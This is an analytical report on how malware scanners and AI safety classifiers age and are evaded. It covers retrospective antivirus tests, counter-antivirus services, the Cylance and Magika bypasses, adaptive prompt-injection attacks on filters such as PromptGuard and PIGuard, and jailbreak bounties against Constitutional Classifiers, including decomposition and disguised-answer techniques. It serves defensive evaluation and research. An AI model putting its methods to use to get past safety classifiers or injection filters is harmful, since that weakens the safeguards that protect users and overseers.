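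A frozen scanner keeps its heuristics and old signatures but receives no new ones. If testers scan only malware that appeared after the freeze, exact signatures detect almost none of it, so the detection rate depends on heuristics and generic signatures.

### Scanners frozen on purpose

*Retrospective Testing* (Marx, 2002) reports how well three-month-old and six-month-old scanners detected new malware. Marx, who worked with the German testing group AV-Test, defined heuristics broadly to include generic signatures and even lucky hits. The table shows the average detection rate across products, followed by the range from worst to best.

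| New malware | Three-month-old scanners | Range | Six-month-old scanners | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro viruses (in office documents) | 86% | 74–94% | 75% | 47–89% |
| Script viruses | 58% | 35–82% | 43% | 17–74% |
| Windows file viruses | 57% | 24–79% | 37% | 8–68% |
| Worms, backdoors and Trojans | 19% | 8–37% | 12% | 3–26% |

The older scanners caught less in every row, by 7 to 20 percentage points. But the type of malware mattered more than the scanner's age. Six-month-old scanners caught a larger share of new macro viruses than three-month-old scanners caught of anything else. Marx blamed the poor results for worms, backdoors and Trojans on their complex structure, which would take a scanner too long to examine in depth. He considered 15% to 55% of new viruses a realistic detection rate for most scanners, although some vendors' marketing staff claimed that heuristics caught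 up to 95%. He concluded that scanners needed updates at least once a week.

These figures come from preliminary tests. Marx had collected more than a year of updates from about 20 programs to trace how quickly each became outdated, but the paper appeared before that larger test was finished. The preliminary tests compared only two ages, so they don't show how the decline began. A scanner that lost most of its ability to catch new Trojans in the first week would produce the same table as one that lost it steadily over three months. The figures also don't show whether any of the malware's writers had tried it on the scanners first.

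The testing lab AV-Comparatives ran similar tests with much shorter gaps. According to WeLiveSecurity's *AV-Comparatives retrospective test and a word about false positives* (2008), the lab froze 16 products on 4 August 2008 and tested them on malware it received up to 31 August. According to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009), a year later it used more than 23,000 samples from a single week. In another test, AV-Comparatives (2010) froze the products on 16 August and used malware that appeared between 17 and 24 August. By 2012 the lab had cut the collection period to about one day, because vendors were releasing signatures for new malware much sooner.

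AV-Comparatives published detailed results in *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012), *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) and *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016). The 2012 row counts only malware that a product caught by scanning. The other two rows also count malware that a product stopped after the malware had started running, with half credit if the product left the decision to the user.

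| Freeze date | Products | New samples | Lowest rate | Median rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2012 | 18 | 4,138 | 47% | 80% | 95% |
| 7 March 2014 | 13 | 1,200 | 57% | 84% | 98% |
| 3 March 2015 | 12 | 1,463 | 47% | 81% | 99% |

In 2012 the typical product missed about a fifth of the malware that appeared within roughly a day of its last update. A scanner barely goes out of date in a day, so most of these misses must come from the difficulty of recognising new malware. AV-Comparatives reported higher scores than in its earlier tests and attributed them to a shorter collection period and to using only one sample of each malware variant. Because it made both changes at once, the improvement can't be attributed to more recently updated scanners alone.

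False alarms complicate the ranking. Qihoo's scanner detected the most malware in 2012, at 95%, but it raised 149 false alarms, nearly twice as many as any other product. Kaspersky's scanner detected 90% with 9 false alarms, and Microsoft's detected 77% with none.

All these products ran offline. Vendors objected that this left out their cloud services, but AV-Comparatives called the objection a marketing excuse. It argued that most cloud services mainly listed known malware, and in June 2012 some products that relied heavily on the cloud still missed many of the March samples. However, AV-Comparatives (2010) had told users not to worry about low percentages in a frozen test if they kept their software up to date. The series is also fairly old, since AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists no tests after 2015.

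The magazine Virus Bulletin tested the same products on malware from before and after a freeze on their updates. *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) introduced this Reactive and Proactive (RAP) test, which originally used malware from each of the three weeks before the product submission deadline and from the week after it. Virus Bulletin later switched to two five-day periods on each side of the freeze. The table shows average product scores for June 2017 (Virus Bulletin, 2017) and February 2018 (*VB100 Comparative Review*, Grooten, 2018). Grooten repeated the test in April 2018. The 2017 averages are for the first of two platforms, and the 2018 averages are for Windows 7.

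| Test | Products | 6–10 days before | 1–5 days before | 1–5 days after | 6–10 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 30 | 88% | 86% | 65% | 48% |
| February 2018 | 32 | 90% | 89% | 83% | 77% |
| April 2018 | 32 | 90% | 87% | 75% | 70% |

The drop in detection at the freeze overstates how much the scanners aged. In the 2018 tests, products could use the cloud when scanning the older malware but had to scan the newer malware offline. Vendors had also had several days to write signatures for the older files. Comparing the two periods after the freeze is fairer, because the same frozen, offline scanner scanned malware from both. Between those periods, detection fell by 17 percentage points in June 2017, but by only five or six in each 2018 test.

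The rate of ageing therefore seems to depend heavily on what malware appears in a given fortnight. Some products' scores even rose. In April 2018, two Panda products caught 44% of the malware from the first five days after the freeze and 51% of the malware from the next five. Many other products scored nearly the same as one another after the freeze, probably because they license the same scanning engine, so the averages cover fewer independent detectors than products.

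Attackers may have influenced all these results, but the tests can't show what happens when attackers concentrate on one old version. The testers kept a frozen copy in the lab while the vendor's customers kept receiving updates, so criminals who checked their files before releasing them had reason to check against the updated products their victims used. Some of the resulting evasions would also have worked on the frozen copy, because a few days of updates leave most heuristics unchanged. The measured declines are best read as ageing plus an unknown amount of adaptation to other versions.

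### Criminals who tested before release

Criminals paid to check whether antivirus products would detect their malware. Public services such as VirusTotal run a file through many antivirus products, but they share it with the antivirus companies, which can then write a signature for it. Counter-antivirus services offer similar scans and promise not to share anything. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* describes one of the largest, which started in 2009 and went offline in May 2017 after two suspects were arrested. Scan4You checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines and charged $30 a month for 100,000 scans, or 15 cents for a single scan. At the monthly rate, a blind attacker with a one-in-100,000 chance of success per attempt would pay an average of about $30 per evasion.

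The operators kept around 40 antivirus products updated and usually blocked the functions that report back to vendors. Their customers were testing against current versions, so a passing result was only reliable until the next update. The antivirus vendor Trend Micro noticed the service in 2012 because somebody in Latvia was checking web addresses against its blocklist minutes before criminals used those addresses in attacks. The same computers made similar checks every day. The timing suggests that the attackers expected their results to expire quickly.

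AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test September 2020* (2020) states that keeping part of a product's detection in the cloud stops malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules. Criminals could still use Scan4You to check web addresses against cloud detection. But every query about a web address went to Trend Micro's own servers, so the company could log the criminals' tests for years and pass what it found to the FBI.

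The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes the harm linked to the service, which had at least thousands of users. One of them used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, and the intrusion cost one retailer about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses. Scan4You let other programs submit files automatically, and Citadel's developer built this function into the toolkit. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion.

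These sums measure the damage done by malware that customers had tested, not the damage the testing added, because some of that malware might have passed the scanners anyway. Neither Trend Micro nor the Justice Department reports detection rates before and after customers altered their files. The case shows that criminals adapted to scanners routinely and cheaply, but not how much they gained by doing so.

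Criminals could still buy similar services after Scan4You closed. On 27 May 2025 authorities seized AVCheck, which SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* describes as one of the largest of its kind. CyberScoop (2025) reported that the operation also took down two linked sites. Those sites sold crypting, which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* covers the same operation without naming AVCheck. According to the department, investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for, and found email addresses and other data that connected the services to known ransomware groups. A criminal who bought both services could disguise a file, check whether antivirus programs detected it, and try again if they did.

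### The Cylance model with and without an attacker

The antivirus company Cylance, which BlackBerry later acquired, advertised its learned detector as able to work for years without updates. In its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), the testing company SE Labs exposed a version of CylancePROTECT from early 2015 to malware from 2016, 2017 and 2018. The old version received no updates, and SE Labs' *All reports* explains that products in this kind of test also have no cloud access. The 2015 version recognised threats that appeared 11 to 33 months after Cylance had built the model, or 25 months on average.

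The 25-month figure and the 17-point drop that other scanners had in a few days measure different things. SE Labs calculated the time between the creation of the model and the first appearance of each threat. If testers choose malware that is about two years newer than the model and the model catches it, the result is about two years. The average therefore depends on which threats the testers chose, and it doesn't measure what share of all new malware the old model would have missed.

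The test also used only nine threats, with five variants of each (The Standard CIO, 2018). SE Labs' *Predictably evil* acknowledges support from Cylance and gives WannaCry and Petya, two notorious outbreaks, as examples of the attacks it drew on. The test is good evidence that a learned model can recognise some malware much newer than itself, but it involved no one trying to evade that model.

On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT without first informing Cylance, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). The researchers had found that the product's model relied heavily on pieces of text inside files and had a strong bias in favour of one video game. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reported that after the researchers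 added harmless text from the game to 384 malicious files, the product missed almost 90% of them. It also missed all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers call their method a "universal bypass".

BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem and promised a fix within days. On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, it announced that it had corrected the scoring in its cloud and would soon update the software on customers' machines. It disputed the word "universal", saying that the technique bypassed only one component of the product and only in certain circumstances. The company had added tampering checks to the part of the program that extracts features from a file, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to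 manipulate.

The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities, was more cautious. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the researchers' success rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests at 50%, and considers the effort for an attacker low in either case. The center expected the patch to block the published text and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave attackers enough room to evade detection. It advised customers to add other layers of protection.

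Many of the altered files belonged to known malware families, and the added text changed the verdict, so ageing can't explain this failure. SE Labs' test had not revealed the weakness because none of the malware in it contained anything designed to exploit the model's bias. A provider who tested an old version only on new malware would be falsely reassured in the same way. The three-day repair required changing the detector, so the published bypass would have kept working on any machine that could not receive the patch.

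### Gmail's file-type model

Researchers had to discover what Cylance's detector relied on, but Google published the weights of Magika, a model that Gmail used in its malware scanning. Magika identifies an attachment's type so that Gmail can send it to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDF files. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, Gmail may never send it to the PDF scanner. Magika's developers had warned that they had not designed it to withstand attacks, but Gmail adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools.

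*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that Magika's public weights were the same as those in Gmail, so an attacker could prepare evasions offline. The researchers tried this on 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. Changing five bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases when the files did not have to keep working. On seven common file formats, where the researchers kept the files functional, changing 13 bytes also misled it in 90% of cases, and attacks with no limit on changes always succeeded.

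Those 13 bytes are a tiny part of most files, but Magika uses only 1,536 bytes of each file, so the attack changed almost 1% of the model's input. Nasr and colleagues also point out that limiting the number of changed bytes matters less for malware than for pictures, because nobody judges a malicious program by its appearance. If the program still runs, changing 1,000 bytes is no more conspicuous than changing ten.

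The 90% figure applies to Magika alone. Gmail has other checks, and the researchers demonstrated a complete evasion with one malicious PDF, under conditions they had chosen to get around those checks. They had Gmail's permission and sent the file only to their own account. The demonstration shows that fooling Magika could let malware through Gmail, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would get past the whole system.

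The obvious fix was to retrain Magika and keep the new weights secret, since random choices in training give each model different weights. This gave only partial protection. With ten changed bytes, evasions developed on one such model worked on another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. Developing evasions against several substitute models at once raised the success rate on the hidden model towards that of a direct attack. Giving the hidden model a different internal structure lowered the rate again but did not stop the attacks.

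Nasr and colleagues then developed a stronger defence, which Google deployed in Gmail. An attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against the defended model in only 20% of cases. Gmail's model now differs from the public one, which anyone can still download and study.

This study measures adaptation almost in isolation, because the researchers attacked the model directly instead of waiting for the mix of files to change. But they were experts from Google and Google DeepMind, and they had a copy of the model's weights. They acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real attackers using this kind of calculation to cause harm through a production system. The criminals who used Scan4You had a simpler method that required no knowledge of how a scanner worked.

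### Ageing and attack in one experiment

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) studies ageing and deliberate evasion together. It applies seven kinds of classifier to Android apps from 2008 to 2020, about 78,000 from real devices and 64,000 from emulators. Some classifiers use static features, such as the permissions an app requests. Others use dynamic features, which count the calls an app makes to the operating system while it runs.

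The study compares a classifier trained on a single year's apps and tested on later years without updates with one that is regularly retrained on all the apps collected so far. The baseline is a test on apps from the same year as the training data.

Without updates, accuracy on unaltered apps fell as the gap between training and testing grew, especially for classifiers trained on apps from 2008 to 2011. Retraining kept accuracy higher and made the different classifiers more consistent, but it did not restore accuracy to the baseline. The study attributes the decline to natural drift, such as changes in Android, in ordinary apps and in the mix of malware families. Nobody attacked these classifiers in this part of the experiment, but real malware authors were trying to evade the detectors of their own time, so the "natural" drift includes the changes they made to do that.

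The study then altered the apps' features to cause wrong verdicts, and accuracy on the altered apps also fell as the gap widened. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger loss. Accuracy on altered apps reflects both the errors caused by the gap and those caused by the alterations, so these results don't prove that older detectors are easier to attack.

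Suppose a classifier classifies 95 of 100 apps correctly in its first year, and an attack reverses 20% of the correct verdicts, leaving 76. Some years later, the classifier gets only 70 right before any attack. If the attack again reverses 20% of the correct verdicts and never corrects a mistake, 56 remain. Accuracy under attack has dropped by 20 points, although the attack is as effective as before.

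The study's attack success rate avoids this problem because it counts only verdicts that were correct before the attack. By this measure, age made less difference. Against classifiers that used static features and were not updated, the main attack reversed 18% of correct verdicts on real-device apps and 22% on emulator apps. With dynamic features, it reversed 0.3% or less. The clearest increases over the baseline were in classifiers that used static features from the early years. In several set-ups, accuracy also fell more steeply on altered apps than on unaltered ones, so age probably makes some detectors easier to attack, but not all.

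The low rates are weak evidence of resistance. A second attack method failed almost completely, mainly because most of its changes disappeared when the study restored the features to permitted values, such as whole numbers for system calls. The experiment also altered lists of features rather than working apps, so some successful changes may be impossible in a real program. The study generated the attacks with a simple substitute model trained on the same data, without querying the classifiers they were meant to fool. The results therefore cover one prepared attack against an ageing detector, but not what an attacker could learn by probing that detector for years.

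The study suggests that retraining on all past data makes training more stable but may slow the classifier's adjustment to new apps. Leaving out old apps could cause security regressions if old malware came back. Retraining also requires labels for new malware, which take time and skilled people to produce.

Some systems save analysts' time with a drift monitor, a second model that picks out files unlike those in the training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot tested whether attackers could get past a malware classifier and its monitor together. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malicious file benign and the monitor did not rank it among the 500 most unusual files, which would go to analysts. The attackers knew 10% of the training data and had to build substitute models from it.

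Larger alterations eventually lowered the attacks' overall success rate against a monitor called CADE, because they made files so unlike the training data that CADE detected them. Some attacks that used large alterations did better against another monitor, Transcendent. It measures how far a file lies from the boundary between malicious and harmless, so a strange file can look normal if it lies far enough on the harmless side. Monitors that vendors install to cope with ageing detectors can also catch some adaptation, but an attacker who knows which monitor is in use can choose alterations to suit it.

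## Attacks on AI safety classifiers and AI-text detectors

The classifiers that guard AI systems have to recognise a harmful request however it is worded, and an attacker can reword it in countless ways without changing its meaning. Attackers have less freedom when they disguise malware, because it still has to run afterwards.

### What these classifiers guard

A classifier that guards a chatbot against jailbreaks reads the user's prompt, the model's reply, or both. If it flags either one, the user gets a standard refusal.

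The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or calendar entry that an AI agent will read while working for the user. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to send messages or delete files, so one that follows the hidden instructions may delete the user's files or send private data to the attacker. An injection filter is meant to detect such instructions before the agent acts on them.

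False positives are a particular problem for injection filters because a user whose agent stops work over a suspicious email has done nothing wrong and still needs the job done. Studies of these filters therefore often report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks succeed.

Either attack must get past the classifier and also get the model behind it to comply. Published success rates normally count only attacks that do both, so a low rate can mean that the model did not comply, even if the classifier caught nothing.

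### Four filters and an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker adjusts the input to the particular detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

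Four of the twelve are filters. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The researchers tested all four on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings, using 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task.

The fixed attack was a template that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack was an automated search that revised the injected text after each result, with up to 800 queries per pairing. The search had access to the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. The table shows the results when the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

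| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The filters raised the median number of queries the attacker needed from 13 to between 21 and 46. Even 46 queries is less than 1% of a day's allowance for an attacker limited to 5,000 queries a day. The medians leave out pairings in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the work somewhat, especially for PIGuard. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but results varied a lot between runs, and several fresh starts might have done better than one long run.

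PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. Some of its resistance may come from flagging harmless text. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' modest protection would remain if they were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. Protect AI's filter reduced completed tasks just as much as PIGuard but still let 90% of the adaptive attacks through. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notices, so a filter could hardly flag them without flagging real notices too.

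The results for a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, show how misleading a fixed test can be. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no filter, so a developer who tested a filter this way would have seen a perfect score that was not due to the filter. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no filter, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

Two other defences in the study rely on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different instruction and checks whether it still takes the same actions. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with full details of how MELON worked. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by at most 19 percentage points, and a long service life gives attackers more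 time to work the design out.

The attack on Data Sentinel, the other secret-based defence, used a model that learned from its results. The model failed almost completely at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. The defence would have looked effective during the early attempts. If attackers learn this way, a first month with few or no successful attacks is weaker evidence that a detector is strong than it would be if every attempt had the same small chance of success.

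The study assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested only whether each defence would fail, not how hard it was to break. Its success rates therefore describe what a determined attacker can achieve within a fixed budget, and they can't be converted into a number of evasions per month.

### People and automated search

The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections by hand and could watch what the agent did with them, but didn't know whether a defence was in place. The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, covering filters and several other kinds of defence. People succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%.

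The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The typical participant therefore did not outperform the search. But a provider with a public detector faces all attackers at once, so the collective figure is the relevant one.

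Success rates per submission from the same competition are much lower and harder to interpret. In one challenge using Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition rewarded shorter injections, so people who had found a working one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each of these counted as another success. The share of submissions that succeed is therefore a poor measure of whether a filter has a gap.

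Automated attacks have also improved since 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, published in October 2026, reports that an automated system built by Anthropic beat human results in 23 of 24 safety evaluations and found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours. Anthropic was looking for faults to fix, but attackers may get similar tools. The advantage people had in the 2025 competition is therefore a poor guide to how long a classifier released today will last.

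### Measuring the gap

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests five fixed and six adaptive attacks against seven prompt-injection defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack on each one worked 21.7% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack.

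| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Average of all seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The success rates of the fixed and adaptive attacks aren't directly comparable. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on that many, so they used 40 cases in which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. The best attack's success rate rose by 11 points even with no defence to adapt to, so that rise must come from the choice of cases and from the attacks being stronger in general. The average rise of 20 points for the defended systems therefore overstates what attackers gained by adapting to the defences.

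PIGuard's rise of 44 points is too large to explain this way. It stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the best adaptive attack succeeded in 20 of 40 cases, compared with 23 without a defence. PromptGuard's result was the same as having no filter. These attackers had less information than those in the 2025 study, since they saw only how the agent behaved and not the filters' scores. The attack that did best against both filters could use up to 200 queries per case.

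Test results also depend on which fixed attacks are used. PromptGuard stopped every attempt in two of the five fixed attacks, but 31.2% of attempts in another succeeded. A test using only the first two would have suggested complete protection. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller, at 11.5 points.

He and colleagues propose their own defence, which trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's task instead of looking for suspicious text. No adaptive attack succeeded in more than three of the 40 Qwen3-4B cases (7.5%). The agent also completed nearly as many user tasks under attack as the undefended model did. The result is promising, but several of the attacks were limited to between 80 and 260 queries per case, and attackers who target this defence may find more effective ones.

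The second study, *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), tests Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for detecting harmful requests and replies. The study's jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows results with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last column gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that adding Llama Guard prevented.

| Attack | Success without Llama Guard | Success with Llama Guard | Successes prevented |
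|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (fixed) | 25.9% | 2.8% | 89% |
| Prepared jailbreaks (fixed) | 25.6% | 8.2% | 68% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive) | 50.0% | 39.9% | 20% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |

Llama Guard helped against direct harmful requests but did almost nothing to stop AutoDAN-Turbo. Its effectiveness also depended on the model it protected. On two other models, it blocked between 3% and 45% of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

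Le and colleagues also tested a defence that updates while it is under attack. After each task, the same underlying model is called separately to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the model judges that one did, the system writes a rule describing what went wrong and gives relevant rules to the agent on later tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against this defence in 17.8% of cases and X-Teaming in 7.8%. Those rates are far lower than the rates against Llama Guard, but the two defences differ in much more than whether they update, so the difference can't be attributed to updating alone. The method also depends on the model detecting the attacks that succeed against it.

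### Classifiers that lasted longer

Some classifiers withstand more than 50 queries. The most heavily tested are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training data from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can revise the list and train new classifiers.

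Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to a range of forbidden questions. These are much more valuable than a prompt that gets one answer, because somebody planning an attack would need answers to many questions.

The first large test offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten test questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants tried for two months and none found one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers* that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. But the prototype they attacked wasn't practical to deploy, because it refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

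An updated version refused far fewer harmless questions. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 prepared jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 prompts still worked, but this is consistent with the strong result in the first test, because each prompt had to work only once, while a universal jailbreak has to work on every question.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public seven days to attack a system guarded by the classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four had a fully universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline.

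If success had been equally likely on each day, the chance of all four successes falling on the last two days would have been less than 1%. The participants were probably learning, and the classifiers did not change during the test. Success may also have come late because Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day and participants had to work through eight questions.

In the test, an automatic grader made the attackers' job easier by showing them whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to judge the answer by trying to follow it. A real attacker also wouldn't have 338 rivals working on the same problem, although as many people could attack a deployed classifier over a longer period.

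One universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely. If chats succeeded independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one in 12 million to one in 54,000. Chats by people who learn from one another are not independent, so the real uncertainty is wider.

### What the later versions changed

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the first design by breaking a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. The design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply, so neither assessed the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with a single classifier that assesses the reply in the context of the prompt.

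This improved security but cost about 50% more to run. The next version therefore used a small classifier to screen everything and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers Claude already produces internally as it writes. For suspicious exchanges, it combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone.

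Testers tried to break all four designs, for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got the guarded model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. The second-to-last column counts attacks that did this for all eight.

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Worked on all eight questions | Real traffic refused |
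|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version also added only roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of early 2025. Even with better security, all three newer designs refused less real traffic than the oldest one.

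The security figures are less certain than the savings. If the final version were no better than the oldest design, testers would have expected to find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Assuming vulnerabilities turned up independently, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions before testing the last two designs, and the classifiers protected different Claude models. The overall trend is convincing, but the drop from 0.9 to 0.5 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries depends on a single vulnerability.

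Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort, although the programme's participants found none. A reward programme can't show that no jailbreak exists, only that its participants didn't find one in a few hundred thousand queries.

For the oldest design, testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that worked on all eight questions. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The 27-hour average understates the strength of the oldest design because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

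Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak methods to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 49% with one method and 32% with the other. Heavy disguise seems to take up some of the model's ability. The large difference between the two methods worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers who keep looking may find one that reduces accuracy less.

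The testers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. A provider can therefore introduce a vulnerability by changing the program that runs a classifier, even if the classifier's weights stay the same.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack beat one deployed classifier with about 660,000 queries and $330, using accounts exempt from bans and learning only whether each query was flagged. Safeguards still differ widely between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions, with estimates of what it costs to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the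 tests.

### Effort without a calendar

These studies measure attackers' effort in queries, hours or dollars. To decide when to retire a version, a provider needs to know how much effort attackers will make each month. Participants in the public test spent about 3,700 hours in one week. Ten people working ten hours a week would take 37 weeks to spend as long. If hours were interchangeable, the same classifier could last five days against the first group or most of a year against the second before anyone completed all eight questions.

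Hours are not really interchangeable, though. One person who works for months may build up skills that hundreds of people trying for a weekend don't, but a large crowd is more likely to include someone with an unusual idea. In the competition, people collectively broke every scenario, while the best individual broke 75%, which suggests that the size of the crowd matters.

Nearly all the attackers in these studies faced a fixed target, and none of the studies varied how long it stayed in service. The self-updating defence changed in response to successful attacks, not after set periods. The Constitutional Classifiers tests compared successive designs, each with a different amount of testing. To isolate the effect of service life, researchers would have to give similar groups of attackers the same detector for, say, one month, six months and a year, and count how many working evasions each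 group had at the end. Without such an experiment, researchers have to estimate the effect from assumptions about how many people attack and how quickly they learn.

### Detectors of machine-written text

None of these experiments covered AI-text detectors, and their success rates can't be applied to them. A jailbreak has to get past a classifier and still get a useful answer from a model. Someone who wants to pass off machine-written text as their own already has the text and only needs a version that means the same thing and that the detector scores as human.

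Automatic rewriting gives attackers a reusable way to evade AI-text detectors. Suppose a company adjusts a rewriting program until its output usually passes one particular detector. This may take many queries, but customers can then put any number of essays through the program without querying the detector again. In this respect the program resembles a universal jailbreak, and it stays useful for as long as the detector has the same weaknesses.

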